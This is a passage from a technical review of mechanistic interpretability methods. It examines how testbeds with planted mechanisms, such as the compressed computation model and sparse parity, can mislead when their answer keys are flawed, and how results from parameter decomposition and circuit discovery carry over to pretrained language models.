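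This is fairly good evidence for the linear assumption, because many researchers expected features to keep splitting as autoencoders grew. It is not conclusive, since a consistent bias in training could also produce stable features, and embedding models may differ from models that generate text. For a more direct comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest planting features under several rival assumptions and seeing which set makes autoencoders behave most like they do on language models.

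## Checking that the network holds the planted mechanisms

Someone who builds activations from random feature directions knows exactly what they contain, but can't be as certain about a trained network. The network may perform the planted skills by a computation nobody planned, its task may contain something the designers overlooked, or several different answers may be equally correct. In each case, a method can be marked down for a right answer or given credit for a wrong one.

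### Skills that share neurons

In their 2025 pruning experiments, Michaud and colleagues asked whether networks trained on compositional multitask sparse parity keep different skills in different neurons. The data had 18 task bits and six atomic subtasks of three bits each. Subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and a composite subtask combining them formed one family, and subtasks 3, 4 and 5 and their composite formed another. The families shared no task bits, so a network could have used separate neurons for each.

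The researchers tried to keep composite 0-1-2 and delete composite 3-4-5:

1. Remove each hidden neuron in turn and measure how much the loss on composite 0-1-2 changes.
2. Delete neurons, starting with those that changed this loss least.
3. Train the remaining network for another 1,000 steps on composite 0-1-2 alone.

Accuracy fell quickly in the second step, but the third often restored it. A network can't learn a composite parity from scratch in 1,000 training steps on composite examples, so a recovery means that part of the original mechanism survived the pruning.

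If the two families had used separate neurons, deleting everything that composite 0-1-2 could spare would have destroyed composite 3-4-5. Some of the skill at composite 3-4-5 often returned during the extra training, which included no examples of it, but with other random seeds it was lost permanently. An answer key that assigns each family its own group of neurons would therefore be right for some of these networks and wrong for others, even though they all learned from the same data.

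Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning procedure is simple and that a better one might separate the skills. Deleting whole neurons can also fail to separate two mechanisms that use the same neurons through different combinations of weights. Parameter decomposition is meant to find such mechanisms. The experiment is evidence against a key made of neurons, but it doesn't show what a key made of weight components should contain.

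They did find a way to remove the unwanted skill reliably. They trained the network further on composite 0-1-2 with a penalty on each neuron's weights:

penalty = λ Σ √(sum of the squared weights of neuron *g*), summed over all neurons *g*

This pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, composite 3-4-5 could not be recovered at any level of pruning. The resulting network lacks the second skill, so it can't serve as a testbed with two separate skills. A researcher who needs the skills to be separated in a known way has to impose that separation during training, for instance with strict interchange intervention training.

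Adam and colleagues also admit that they could not establish whether the network they used to test the loss kernel keeps addition and division separate, and they call its ground truth only "partially known". Yet they introduce their next experiment by saying they have established that the kernel can identify ground-truth functional separation, which is more than this test can support.

The obvious check, before running any discovery method, is to ablate parts of the network and see which skills fail. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a control experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy the token that had followed the query earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different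 groups of components in six trained networks, and the team's circuit discovery procedure found differences in both structure and function in those networks. Had it found none, they would have had good reason to blame the procedure rather than doubt that the networks held two mechanisms.

### 100 functions on 50 neurons

The compressed computation model is the clearest case of a task that contained something unintended. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced it to test APD, the earlier of the two parameter decomposition methods. Real networks probably carry out more computations than they have neurons, so a decomposition method should be able to separate computations that share neurons.

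The input is a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. For each input *x*ᵢ, the network should return *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ). A fixed random matrix E assigns each input its own unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. An MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and adds its result back, and the transpose Eᵀ maps the stream to 100 outputs. Only the MLP is trained. The stream already carries *x*ᵢ, so the MLP apparently only has to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

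One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly. A naive solution would use the 50 neurons for 50 functions and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is active, its average squared error is

½ ∫ *x*² d*x* from 0 to 1 = 1/6

and averaging over all 100 functions gives 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all 100 inputs much alike, spreading the work for each over several neurons.

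This looked like computation in superposition, in which a network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons by relying on few inputs being active at once. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the researchers suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, but they could not settle the question, so they called it "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

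APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. As a check, the researchers repeatedly ablated half of the components. The error rose only slightly when they spared the components for the active inputs, and rose a lot when they didn't. Some components also helped compute a second function.

### The mixing matrix

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found the problem by writing out what the MLP has to learn. Their team included Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped to create the original model. The network's output is

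EᵀE**x** + the MLP's contribution

If the 100 directions were perpendicular, EᵀE would be the identity matrix I, and the first term would be exactly **x**. Random directions overlap a little, so EᵀE equals I − M, where M is a matrix of small numbers. To reach the target of **x** + ReLU(**x**), the MLP has to supply

ReLU(**x**) + M**x**

Suppose the directions for inputs 3 and 8 overlap by 0.03. When input 3 is 1 and everything else is 0, the stream alone puts 0.03 on output 8, where the target is 0. The MLP should correct this by adding −0.03. M therefore mixes other inputs into each label, which nobody intended.

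It would be natural to expect this extra job to make the task harder. Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain MLP on ReLU(**x**) + M**x** and varied M:

- With M calculated from a random embedding, they reproduced the original results. A matrix of random numbers had a similar effect.
- With M set to zero, the MLP did not beat the naive loss on sparse inputs.
- As they increased the typical size of M's entries from zero, the loss fell until the size reached about 0.03. At large sizes it rose again.
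- When they trained an MLP with M and then continued training without it, the loss went straight back to the naive level.

The last experiment rules out one defence of the original reading, that M only helped training find a solution that then works without M. If that were true, the advantage should have remained without M.

The weights suggest how the network used M. An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. Each neuron mostly reads from and writes to the 50 directions with positive eigenvalues. A likely explanation, which goes slightly beyond what Bhagat and colleagues show, is that M makes some directions affect the label more than others. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2. In directions with positive eigenvalues, M**x** adds to the **x**/2 part and makes the label larger. In the other directions, it cancels some of that part. A network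 with 50 neurons can then fit the half of the directions that matters most and ignore the rest with little added error. Without M, ignoring any one direction would add as much error as ignoring any other.

Bhagat and colleagues also calculated weights from M alone. These weights beat the naive loss for a range of sizes of M, but by less than the trained network did. The researchers have not fully reverse-engineered the model, which is why their title includes "probably". Their case is still strong, because the advantage over the naive loss appears when M is present and disappears when it is absent.

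One weakness is that the naive loss of 0.083 applies to labels without mixing. By a rough calculation, ignoring M**x** would add about 0.03 to the naive solution's loss at the original width, so the gap between it and the trained network was larger than it appeared. The larger gap still doesn't support the original interpretation, because the gap depended on M either way.

Three choices in the original work probably helped hide the problem. The researchers picked a width of 1,000 because the trained network beat the naive solution there. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, close to where mixing helps most, so the researchers may have unknowingly selected for the flaw. They also measured a neuron's contribution by multiplying how strongly it reads input *i* by how strongly it affects output *i*. This measure leaves out any path from an input to a different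 output, such as from input 3 to output 8. Finally, they evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Bhagat and colleagues found that sparse and dense inputs lead to two different solutions, which would explain why performance seemed to depend so little on sparsity.

APD may still have split the weights correctly, since a method can accurately describe a network that does something unexpected. But its success on this model no longer shows that it can separate computations in superposition.

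### Training on the fourth power of the error

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim presented a version that appears to do what the original was meant to do (*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*). They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero and leaves the 100 ReLU functions as the whole task. With that change alone, the network learned the naive solution, so they also replaced the squared error in the loss with the fourth power of the error.

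Squared error treats one error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 as equally bad. With the fourth power, the single large error counts a hundred times as much as the small ones combined. The naive solution makes large errors on half of the functions, so this loss favours a network that computes all of them fairly well.

They compared the solutions by the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the error across the 100 functions. This coefficient is 1 when half of the errors are zero and the other half are equal. Networks trained on squared error scored 0.999. Networks trained with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 scored between 0.028 and 0.046, so the low value is not specific to an exponent of 4. The coefficient varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds.

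Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out most of the mechanism. Each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights roughly invert the input weights, which identifies the active codeword. To test this, they gave one input's codeword neurons the activation strengths that another input had produced. In every case they tried, the largest output belonged to the input whose codeword neurons they had used.

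They also rebuilt the network from its list of codewords and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained one, while the naive solution's was about 28 times as high. They can't yet fully explain the extra 13% of loss, which comes from variation among individual weights.

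This is much better evidence than there was for the original model, because it includes a control for the known flaw, a description of the mechanism, an intervention and a reconstruction. The plan is to use the network as ground truth for testing APD and its successor, SPD. For the input weights, the natural answer key is one part per codeword. The analysis doesn't determine whether the output weights are one mechanism or a hundred, which researchers had already disagreed about in the original model.

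### One output mechanism or a hundred

APD split the original model's output matrix into 100 parts, roughly one for each input. SPD split it into 50 rank-one pieces, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these belong to a single part of rank 50. They say they were originally unsure whether each function had its own mechanism for writing its result to the residual stream, or whether the whole matrix was one mechanism that writes whatever the neurons produce.

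They prefer SPD's answer for several reasons. When a single input was active, SPD marked many of the 50 pieces as necessary at once, as expected if the pieces form a unit. SPD's parts also matched the network's neuron contributions more closely than APD's did, and didn't partly represent second functions. They attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of *k*, the number of components it keeps active.

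However, SPD's answer also depends on the strength of its penalty on importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty too strong, SPD split the output matrix into roughly one piece per input, much as APD had. The importance values fell well below 1 and the masked network reproduced the original poorly, which were signs of a problem. SPD's usual answer is probably better, but the evidence for it comes largely from SPD, the method being tested.

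The same question arises in versions of the model that spread the neurons over several layers. These versions test whether a method can find mechanisms that no single layer contains.

| Version | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 50 neurons, 100 functions | 100 parts, including the output weights | 100 input parts, one output part of rank 50 |
| 2 layers of 25 neurons, 100 functions | Parts that span both layers, more of them covering two functions | 100 input parts, one output part of rank 50 across both layers |
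| 3 layers of 17 neurons, 102 functions | Struggled with more than two layers | 102 input parts, one output part of rank 51 across all three layers |

SPD's results on the deeper versions varied with the random seed. In the two-layer version, the neurons' contributions were also slightly too large in SPD's parts, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why. Both deeper versions keep the residual connection, so their layers together must still supply ReLU(**x**) + M**x**. Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the one-layer model, but the same algebra applies, so the deeper versions probably have the same flaw.

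### Many explanations of one network

A method could also return an answer that differs from the key but is just as good. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched an XOR network and found 85 perfect circuits, each with hundreds of interpretations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the same network for neurons that play the role of each algorithm's variables. They found 159 ways to match variables to neurons so that interchange interventions had exactly the predicted effect, and both algorithms had such matches. An explanation can therefore pass an intervention test without being the only correct one.

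The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the two hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Some of these counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

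Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for its purpose, such as predicting or controlling a network. That is reasonable for someone using an explanation, but scoring against a single answer key would mark thousands of equally valid answers wrong. They also suggest stricter criteria, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network or give causal evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter.

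Bayat Makou and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in June 2026, in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control. They ran the circuit discovery method ACDC three times for each condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

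The circuits looked different. On average, circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their combined connections, depending on the model. A researcher might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in three main ways:

- They started with the connections that all five conditions shared, then added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.76 on that band and by 0.73 on the other conditions. Connections that looked specific to one band thus helped almost equally everywhere.
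- They kept only the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, this closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared connections and the complete circuits.
- They replaced a model's internal activations on words from one band with those from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

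Much of the variation was noise. In the largest model, as few as 21% of the connections recurred in all three runs on the same band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the data from the other runs.

They conclude that the 75 circuits carry out the same computation. The control with two known rules supports this by showing that their tests can detect a real difference. But the tests could have missed advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points, and they did not look for specialisation inside individual components. The results were also less clear for the smallest model, which performed the task poorly.

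These circuits probably differ in which redundant connections they include, whereas many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found contradict one another. A researcher writing an answer key can accept circuits with interchangeable connections as equivalent, but when explanations describe different algorithms, the researcher needs more evidence or has to admit that the key is undecided.

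How researchers test a circuit also affects whether they notice any of this. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component once the method has selected one of them, which can make a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the shared connections, accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

### A checklist for the answer key

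1. Intervene on the network before running the discovery method. Ablate or swap the parts that should carry out each planted skill, and measure the effect on every skill, including those that should not change. Then try at least one rival explanation. If the interventions can't distinguish it from the planned one, the key should list both.

2. Write out exactly what the trainable weights have to produce, including the effects of residual connections and fixed matrices. Retrain the network without any term that the planned mechanism doesn't need, and also continue training the finished network without it. If performance falls back to that of a naive solution, the network was relying on that term.

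3. Train several networks with different seeds, and check each one. Run the discovery method several times on each network too. For circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that most runs select.

4. Score what the method's output does as well as how closely it matches the key. If a circuit differs from the planted one, run it with only the connections that the method selected, and test it on every planted skill. Where the key itself is in dispute, as with the compressed computation model's output matrix, report the score under each version.

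## How far success carries over to pretrained language models

Someone who reports that a discovery method "works" on a pretrained network, which comes with no answer key, could mean any of four things:

- The method runs on it at a reasonable cost.
- The output looks sensible to the people who read it.
- Competing methods come out in the same order as on the testbed.
- The output is correct, so the groups or components match mechanisms that the network really has.

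Plenty of evidence shows that mechanism discovery methods run on pretrained language models and produce output that looks sensible. There is much less evidence on whether rankings of the methods on networks with planted skills carry over to these models, and very little on whether the output is correct.

### What the methods have run on

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to transformers and tried it on GPT-2 small. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model with VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), the version of SPD that includes ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In May 2026, Rai and colleagues introduced Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which groups inputs before searching for circuits. The table lists these and the earlier attempts.

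| Method | Network | What the run covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering (2023) | Pythia language model, 19 million parameters without embeddings | 10,000 tokens |
| L3D (2025) | TinyStories language model, 8 million parameters | One attention block |
| Loss kernel (2025) | Inception-v1, an image classifier | 10,000 images |
| SPD (2025) | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Two sentences |
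| VPD (2026) | Four-layer language model, 67 million parameters | 24 weight matrices |
| Data-driven Circuit Discovery (2026) | Three language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters | Datasets of known tasks |

Only Data-driven Circuit Discovery used models with billions of parameters, and the researchers chose the tasks its inputs came from. Chrisman and colleagues limited L3D to one block to save memory and time. Michaud and colleagues called their gradient method "neither very principled nor scalable".

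Running on a language model is weak evidence that a procedure works there, since all of these procedures would also return an answer on a network with random weights. Success on a testbed also doesn't show which settings will work on a real model. Chrisman and colleagues had L3D keep 10% of its scores on the language model, as they had on their toy networks, although they thought 10% was too few for one of the toy networks.

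### Output that looks sensible

Michaud and colleagues took tokens that the Pythia model predicted with at least 90% probability and sorted them into 400 groups. Many of the groups, but not all, showed some coherent behaviour. They repeated this on a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one group, the model predicted "time" after "Once upon a". In another, it predicted a noun from earlier in the story. The second group is more interesting, because anyone could find the first by searching the text for common phrases.

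L3D split a language model's attention block into 100 subnetworks. Chrisman and colleagues looked at the tokens each one affected most and thought that most subnetworks did something recognisable, such as affecting the prediction of "you" after "Thank" or of names after "Lily and". They describe the ten subnetworks in their main table as cherry-picked and the results as primarily qualitative. In six of the ten, all five top examples end with the same word, so sorting the text by its last word would produce lists that look just as tidy.

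L3D's reconstruction error on the language model was 40%. This is hard to judge, because its error on the toy model of superposition was 19% even though it found the right directions. On an image model, the error was lower (23%) than on the language model, but many of the subnetworks seemed harder to interpret.

Bushnaq and colleagues used a more controlled test. They showed a language model several inputs on which one subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. They compared VPD with transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. Once they ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer.

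A good score here shows that a subcomponent responds to a recognisable kind of input, but not that the network uses the subcomponent as a unit. Autoencoders that are partly random have scored nearly as well as trained ones on a similar measure, so the comparison should include a decomposition with random parts.

### A slope close to the prediction

Gradient clustering was also tested against a numerical prediction. Across six Pythia models, loss scaled as model size to the power of −0.083. If the quantization hypothesis is right, a plot of cluster size against rank should then have a slope of about −1.08. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, which they count as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

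The result on sparse parity makes the agreement less reassuring. The planted slope there was −1.4, but the method measured about −1.1, which is too shallow by 0.3. Michaud and colleagues didn't apply this error to the Pythia result, so what follows is an inference. If the method flattened the Pythia slope by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.54. That differs from the prediction by 0.46, more than twice the stated uncertainty. Under the theory, a slope of −1.54 would mean that making a model ten times larger removes about 71% of the removable loss, whereas the measured scaling implies about 17%.

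The correction may not carry over. The bias depends on how noisy the gradients are, how many inputs each skill has and which ranks the researcher uses, and all of these differ between parity and text. But if the measured slope is too flat by even 0.2, the typical error in the team's simulations, the true slope is −1.44. The prediction also concerns all text, while the sample contained only tokens that the model already predicted confidently. The measured slope is therefore very weak evidence for the theory, and almost no evidence about whether individual clusters are correct.

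### Tokens that need several skills

Every input in multitask sparse parity is monogenic, meaning that it depends on only one quantum. Gradient clustering relies on this because it puts each input in exactly one group. Michaud and colleagues checked whether language is similar by tracking the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes. If a token depends on one quantum, its loss should drop once, at the size where models learn that quantum. The loss on most tokens dropped at several sizes, which suggests that those tokens depend on several quanta.

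Grouping tokens by gradient similarity is difficult when a token needs more than one quantum. Suppose the quanta have equally large, perpendicular gradients, and a token's gradient is the sum of its quanta's gradients. A token that needs quanta A and B then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a token that needs only A and with one that needs only B. The method has to group it with one of them or start a new group. A token that needs A and C has a similarity of 0.5 with the token that needs A and B, so chains of partly similar tokens connect groups that ought to be separate.

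The number of possible groups also grows quickly. 400 quanta can form 79,800 pairs, so a cluster may represent a common combination rather than a single skill. Its size would then not measure how often the model uses any one quantum, and the slope would lose its intended meaning.

Michaud and colleagues used the method to sort tokens that the model predicted with very low loss, partly because they thought these were more likely to be monogenic. This probably helped, but such tokens contribute little to the model's average loss, most of which comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

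They also removed many tokens that the model could predict by induction, which means copying what followed the same words earlier in the text, partly because the method had trouble grouping these tokens together in early experiments. Induction is one of the best-understood mechanisms in transformers, so this was close to a test with a known answer, and the method did badly. This is probably because copied tokens can be any word, so their gradients have little in common near the output.

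The distinction between monogenic and polygenic may also not apply to language. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per model size. They also found that language losses did not fall into the two clear groups seen on sparse parity when a network has learned only some of the subtasks.

### Image groups compared with WordNet

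After using the loss kernel on modular arithmetic, Adam and colleagues applied it to Inception-v1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They compared the results with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy in which, for example, a terrier is a dog and a dog is an animal. For each image, they found the 30 images with different labels whose losses were most strongly correlated with its own. These neighbours shared a WordNet category with the image more often than expected by chance.

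Comparing the groups with WordNet is better than asking whether they look sensible, because the WordNet hierarchy existed beforehand. The kernel also showed no coherent structure before training, so the pattern isn't just a property of the photographs. But WordNet describes what the labels mean, not how the network recognises them. Adam and colleagues call it a natural but only partial source of ground truth.

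The answer also depends on a setting, γ, which controls how close the changed weights stay to the trained ones. An image's neighbours tended to share its colours when γ was low and its category when γ was high. Both results could be true of the network, since it may well use colour for some purposes and category for others. Results at high values of γ agreed closely with one another, which is reassuring. But a researcher who chose γ because its results matched WordNet could no longer use WordNet as an independent check.

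Another of their experiments is closer to a planted test. They trained Inception-v1 with wrong labels on 1,000 of its training images, so the model could fit those images only by memorising them. The mislabelled images formed a separate cluster. They could also be told apart from normal images by how much their loss varied under small weight changes, with an AUROC of 0.958.

Here the researchers knew which images a realistic network had to memorise, and the method found them. But they didn't know how the network memorised them. It might memorise each one separately, in which case the images would belong together because they are all easily disturbed, not because they share a mechanism.

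### Whether rankings carry over

A testbed with unrealistic networks can still be useful if it ranks methods in the right order. Checking this requires running the same methods on the testbed and on a language model. For autoencoders, several patterns appeared in both, such as Matryoshka autoencoders doing well on quality but badly on reconstruction. For circuits, the results were mixed. Averaged gradients did well everywhere, but the best method on GPT-2 small did worse than random scores on the planted network. InterpBench's realism check is encouraging, but its "natural" networks were also tiny and did one task each.

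Existing comparisons of parameter decomposition methods don't show whether methods rank the same way on toy models and language models. The 2025 paper on SPD compared it with APD on toy models, and Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on a language model, but no pair of methods appears in both papers.

The comparison with transcoders also shows that a ranking can change with the training objective. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with each method's sparse version and measured how much the loss rose. VPD did better for a given number of active parts, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output, which gave VPD an advantage on this test. When they matched the training objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. It still performed better than the transcoders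 when the test differed from the training objective.

One property carried over from the toy models. In the hidden-identity model, SPD left its spare subcomponents unused and did not split the planted mechanisms further. Bushnaq and colleagues tested for the same behaviour on the language model by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, and VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 each time. The number of active transcoder units, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available.

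This is probably the best evidence that a toy result predicted something about parameter decomposition on a language model. The researchers had a theoretical reason to expect the result, and the prediction could easily have failed. A stable number of parts doesn't show that they are the right parts, though, since a consistently biased method could also return a stable number.

### What interventions on real models show

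When the true mechanism isn't known, researchers can test a proposed one by changing it and checking whether the network responds as expected. Christensen and Smith tried this on GPT-2 small with a sentence about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and another about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first MLP, they found two subcomponents that were active only on Bryant's name and one that was active only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one athlete in the original model made the correct sport much less likely in that athlete's sentence and had little effect on the other sentence.

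Christensen and Smith first tested their version of SPD on a small transformer that learned induction. The network had to find an earlier copy of a special token and repeat whatever came after it. In the expected solution, one layer marks the token that follows the special one, and the next layer finds the marked token and copies it. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 possible tokens. This fits the expected solution, though they note that the ground truth is hard to establish even in a transformer this small.

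The move to GPT-2 exposed a problem that researchers could easily miss when testing on a full toy dataset. Two sentences use only a small part of the model, so a decomposition can write a new shortcut into the weights they don't use, while its pieces still add up to the original weights and reproduce the right answers. Christensen and Smith report that they often saw signs of this in the last layer. They discouraged it by replacing only some layers at a time during training, so the decomposition couldn't rely on a shortcut being present.

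A precise intervention doesn't show where a model stores a fact. Christensen and Smith removed the whole MLP layer where editing a fact about basketball works best, and concluded from the result that the fact is not stored there. An edit can succeed by adding a new association, regardless of what the model was doing before.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a more demanding prediction about attention. Language models often have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In their model, VPD found a pair of subcomponents, spread over several heads, whose interaction favoured recent tokens. They then removed different subcomponents of the layer's query weights, which help determine where each position attends. Attention to recent tokens fell greatly only when they removed the query subcomponent from this pair. This is good evidence that the subcomponent works as they predicted, since many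 other results were possible.

They also edited one subcomponent so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but they had picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism, so a successful edit is weak evidence that a method has found the mechanism.

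### VPD under adversarial ablation

VPD divided the 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were ever important. On average, it marked 205 of them as important at each token position. If the model's output depends only on these, removing the rest should change it very little.

The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed or scaled down the subcomponents according to their importance, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the rule. The original model had a loss in that range when it had completed only 8% to 12% of its training, so the parts marked as unimportant contribute noticeably to performance.

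The adversarial test searches for the most damaging combination of ablations. It can fully or partly remove unimportant subcomponents, but not those with an importance of 1. Each step of the search adjusts the ablations to do more damage. The table gives the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and ablated models, which is 0 when the predictions are identical.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
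|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most about 11. After 160 steps, the ablated model therefore performs worse than one that has learned nothing.

Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme example to explain why the test is so strict. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input that produces the right output on that input alone, then add one more component so that they all sum to the original weights. With only the relevant component switched on, this decomposition would reproduce the model perfectly, but it would be a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the model works. The test rules it out by requiring that any combination of unimportant components can be left on or switched off, because this decomposition fails as soon as other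 components are switched on.

A weaker test can be misleading, as an example from the language model shows. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction. When they tested candidates only by removing everything else, 14 seemed to be enough, but those 14 failed completely under adversarial ablation. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, right after "u", a search that included adversarial ablations kept 162 subcomponents.

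It isn't clear how robust a decomposition should be to ablations. A language model's mechanisms probably overlap slightly, and an adversary could combine many small overlaps into a large change even if the decomposition were right. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer, but suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations people would realistically perform. They still think VPD should be more robust than it is.

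Planted networks could provide a baseline for the figures in the table. Researchers could run the same search on a toy model that VPD has decomposed correctly and measure how quickly the divergence grows, though a larger model might behave differently.

More fundamentally, there may be no correct list of mechanisms to find, since Bushnaq and colleagues leave open whether such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. They also say that importance is a matter of degree, and propose a future version of their method that could describe the same computation in more or less detail. If they are right, two decompositions of a language model could differ without either being wrong. Researchers could still test how well each one predicts the effects of interventions, but there would be no single true set to compare them with.

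### Mixtures of known tasks

Researchers can get a partial answer key for a pretrained model by mixing inputs from tasks it already performs. They know which task each input came from, and they can collect evidence about whether the model handles the tasks differently. This gives them more to check against than ordinary text does, but less than a planted network does, because nobody designed the pretrained model's mechanisms.

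Data-driven Circuit Discovery works as follows:

1. For each input, estimate how much every connection in the model contributes to the answer.
2. Keep the strongest connections, up to 99% of the total contribution, and record only whether each connection is on the list.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers and group similar inputs with *k*-means, a standard clustering method.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group.

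Rai and colleagues tested this on three mixtures of tasks, and every group the method formed contained inputs from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the tasks were completing a sentence with the right name and continuing a repeated sequence. The method formed four groups for names and three for sequences. Circuits from these groups worked well on their own group's task and badly on the other, while circuits from random groups worked on both.

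The method chose the number of groups itself here, which makes the result more convincing. But sentences about people don't look like repeated sequences, so a procedure that read only the text could also separate them. A comparison with random grouping can't rule this out. The circuits are better evidence than the groups, because they show that the two sets of inputs rely on different connections.

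Variants of a single task are a harder test. Rai and colleagues changed features such as the number of people in a sentence, or which of several objects the question asked about. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on the other. This gave 136 comparisons across three models:

| Result | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 |
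| Only one of the circuits works on both variants | 86 |
| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 |

The seven pairs in the bottom row are the clearest cases of different mechanisms. The method largely separated their variants, placing between 87% and 100% of inputs in a group dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random grouping. But the circuits from these groups showed a clear boundary in only four pairs, compared with two for random groups. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

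Some of those 129 results may be correct. If each circuit works on the other variant, the model may well be using one mechanism, and a good method should find no boundary. That could apply to 43 pairs. The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous, because one variant might use everything the other uses and more. For example, in Qwen2.5, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. A method that looked no better than random on pairs like this has probably missed something.

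Rai and colleagues also made the within-task tests easier by giving the method the number of variants, because choosing the number automatically had produced too many groups. The answer key isn't independent of the method, since both use the same kind of estimate of each connection's contribution. If that estimate missed an important connection, both could be wrong in the same way.

### Whether a sound method must pass on compiled networks

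Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, whose weights are simpler. A method that fails on compiled transformers would therefore be unsound. They accept that a method could work on compiled transformers and still fail on trained ones.

Compiled networks are easier because they are smaller and sparser and contain fewer things to find, but they can also lack something that a method needs, which weakens the argument. ACDC did badly on two compiled programs when researchers replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when they used zeros instead. APD struggled on a hand-coded network, perhaps because it had not been trained. Gradients were also very small in the InterpBench networks, which may have harmed a method that depends on them.

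In theory, L3D could fail on a compact, hand-coded network and still work on a language model. The method assumes that gradients are a good guide even to large changes in the weights. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that this works because large models have far more parameters than they need, so their loss changes smoothly over a wide region. A compact, hand-coded network may not have this property.

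This reply is inferred from several separate cases. None of them shows a method failing on compiled weights and then giving correct results on a pretrained model, which would be hard to show without knowing the pretrained model's actual mechanism. The closest example is exact patching, which did worse than random on MIB's planted network and best on GPT-2 small. But the planted network was trained to follow its circuit rather than compiled, and the GPT-2 score measured how well circuits reproduced behaviour, not whether they were correct.

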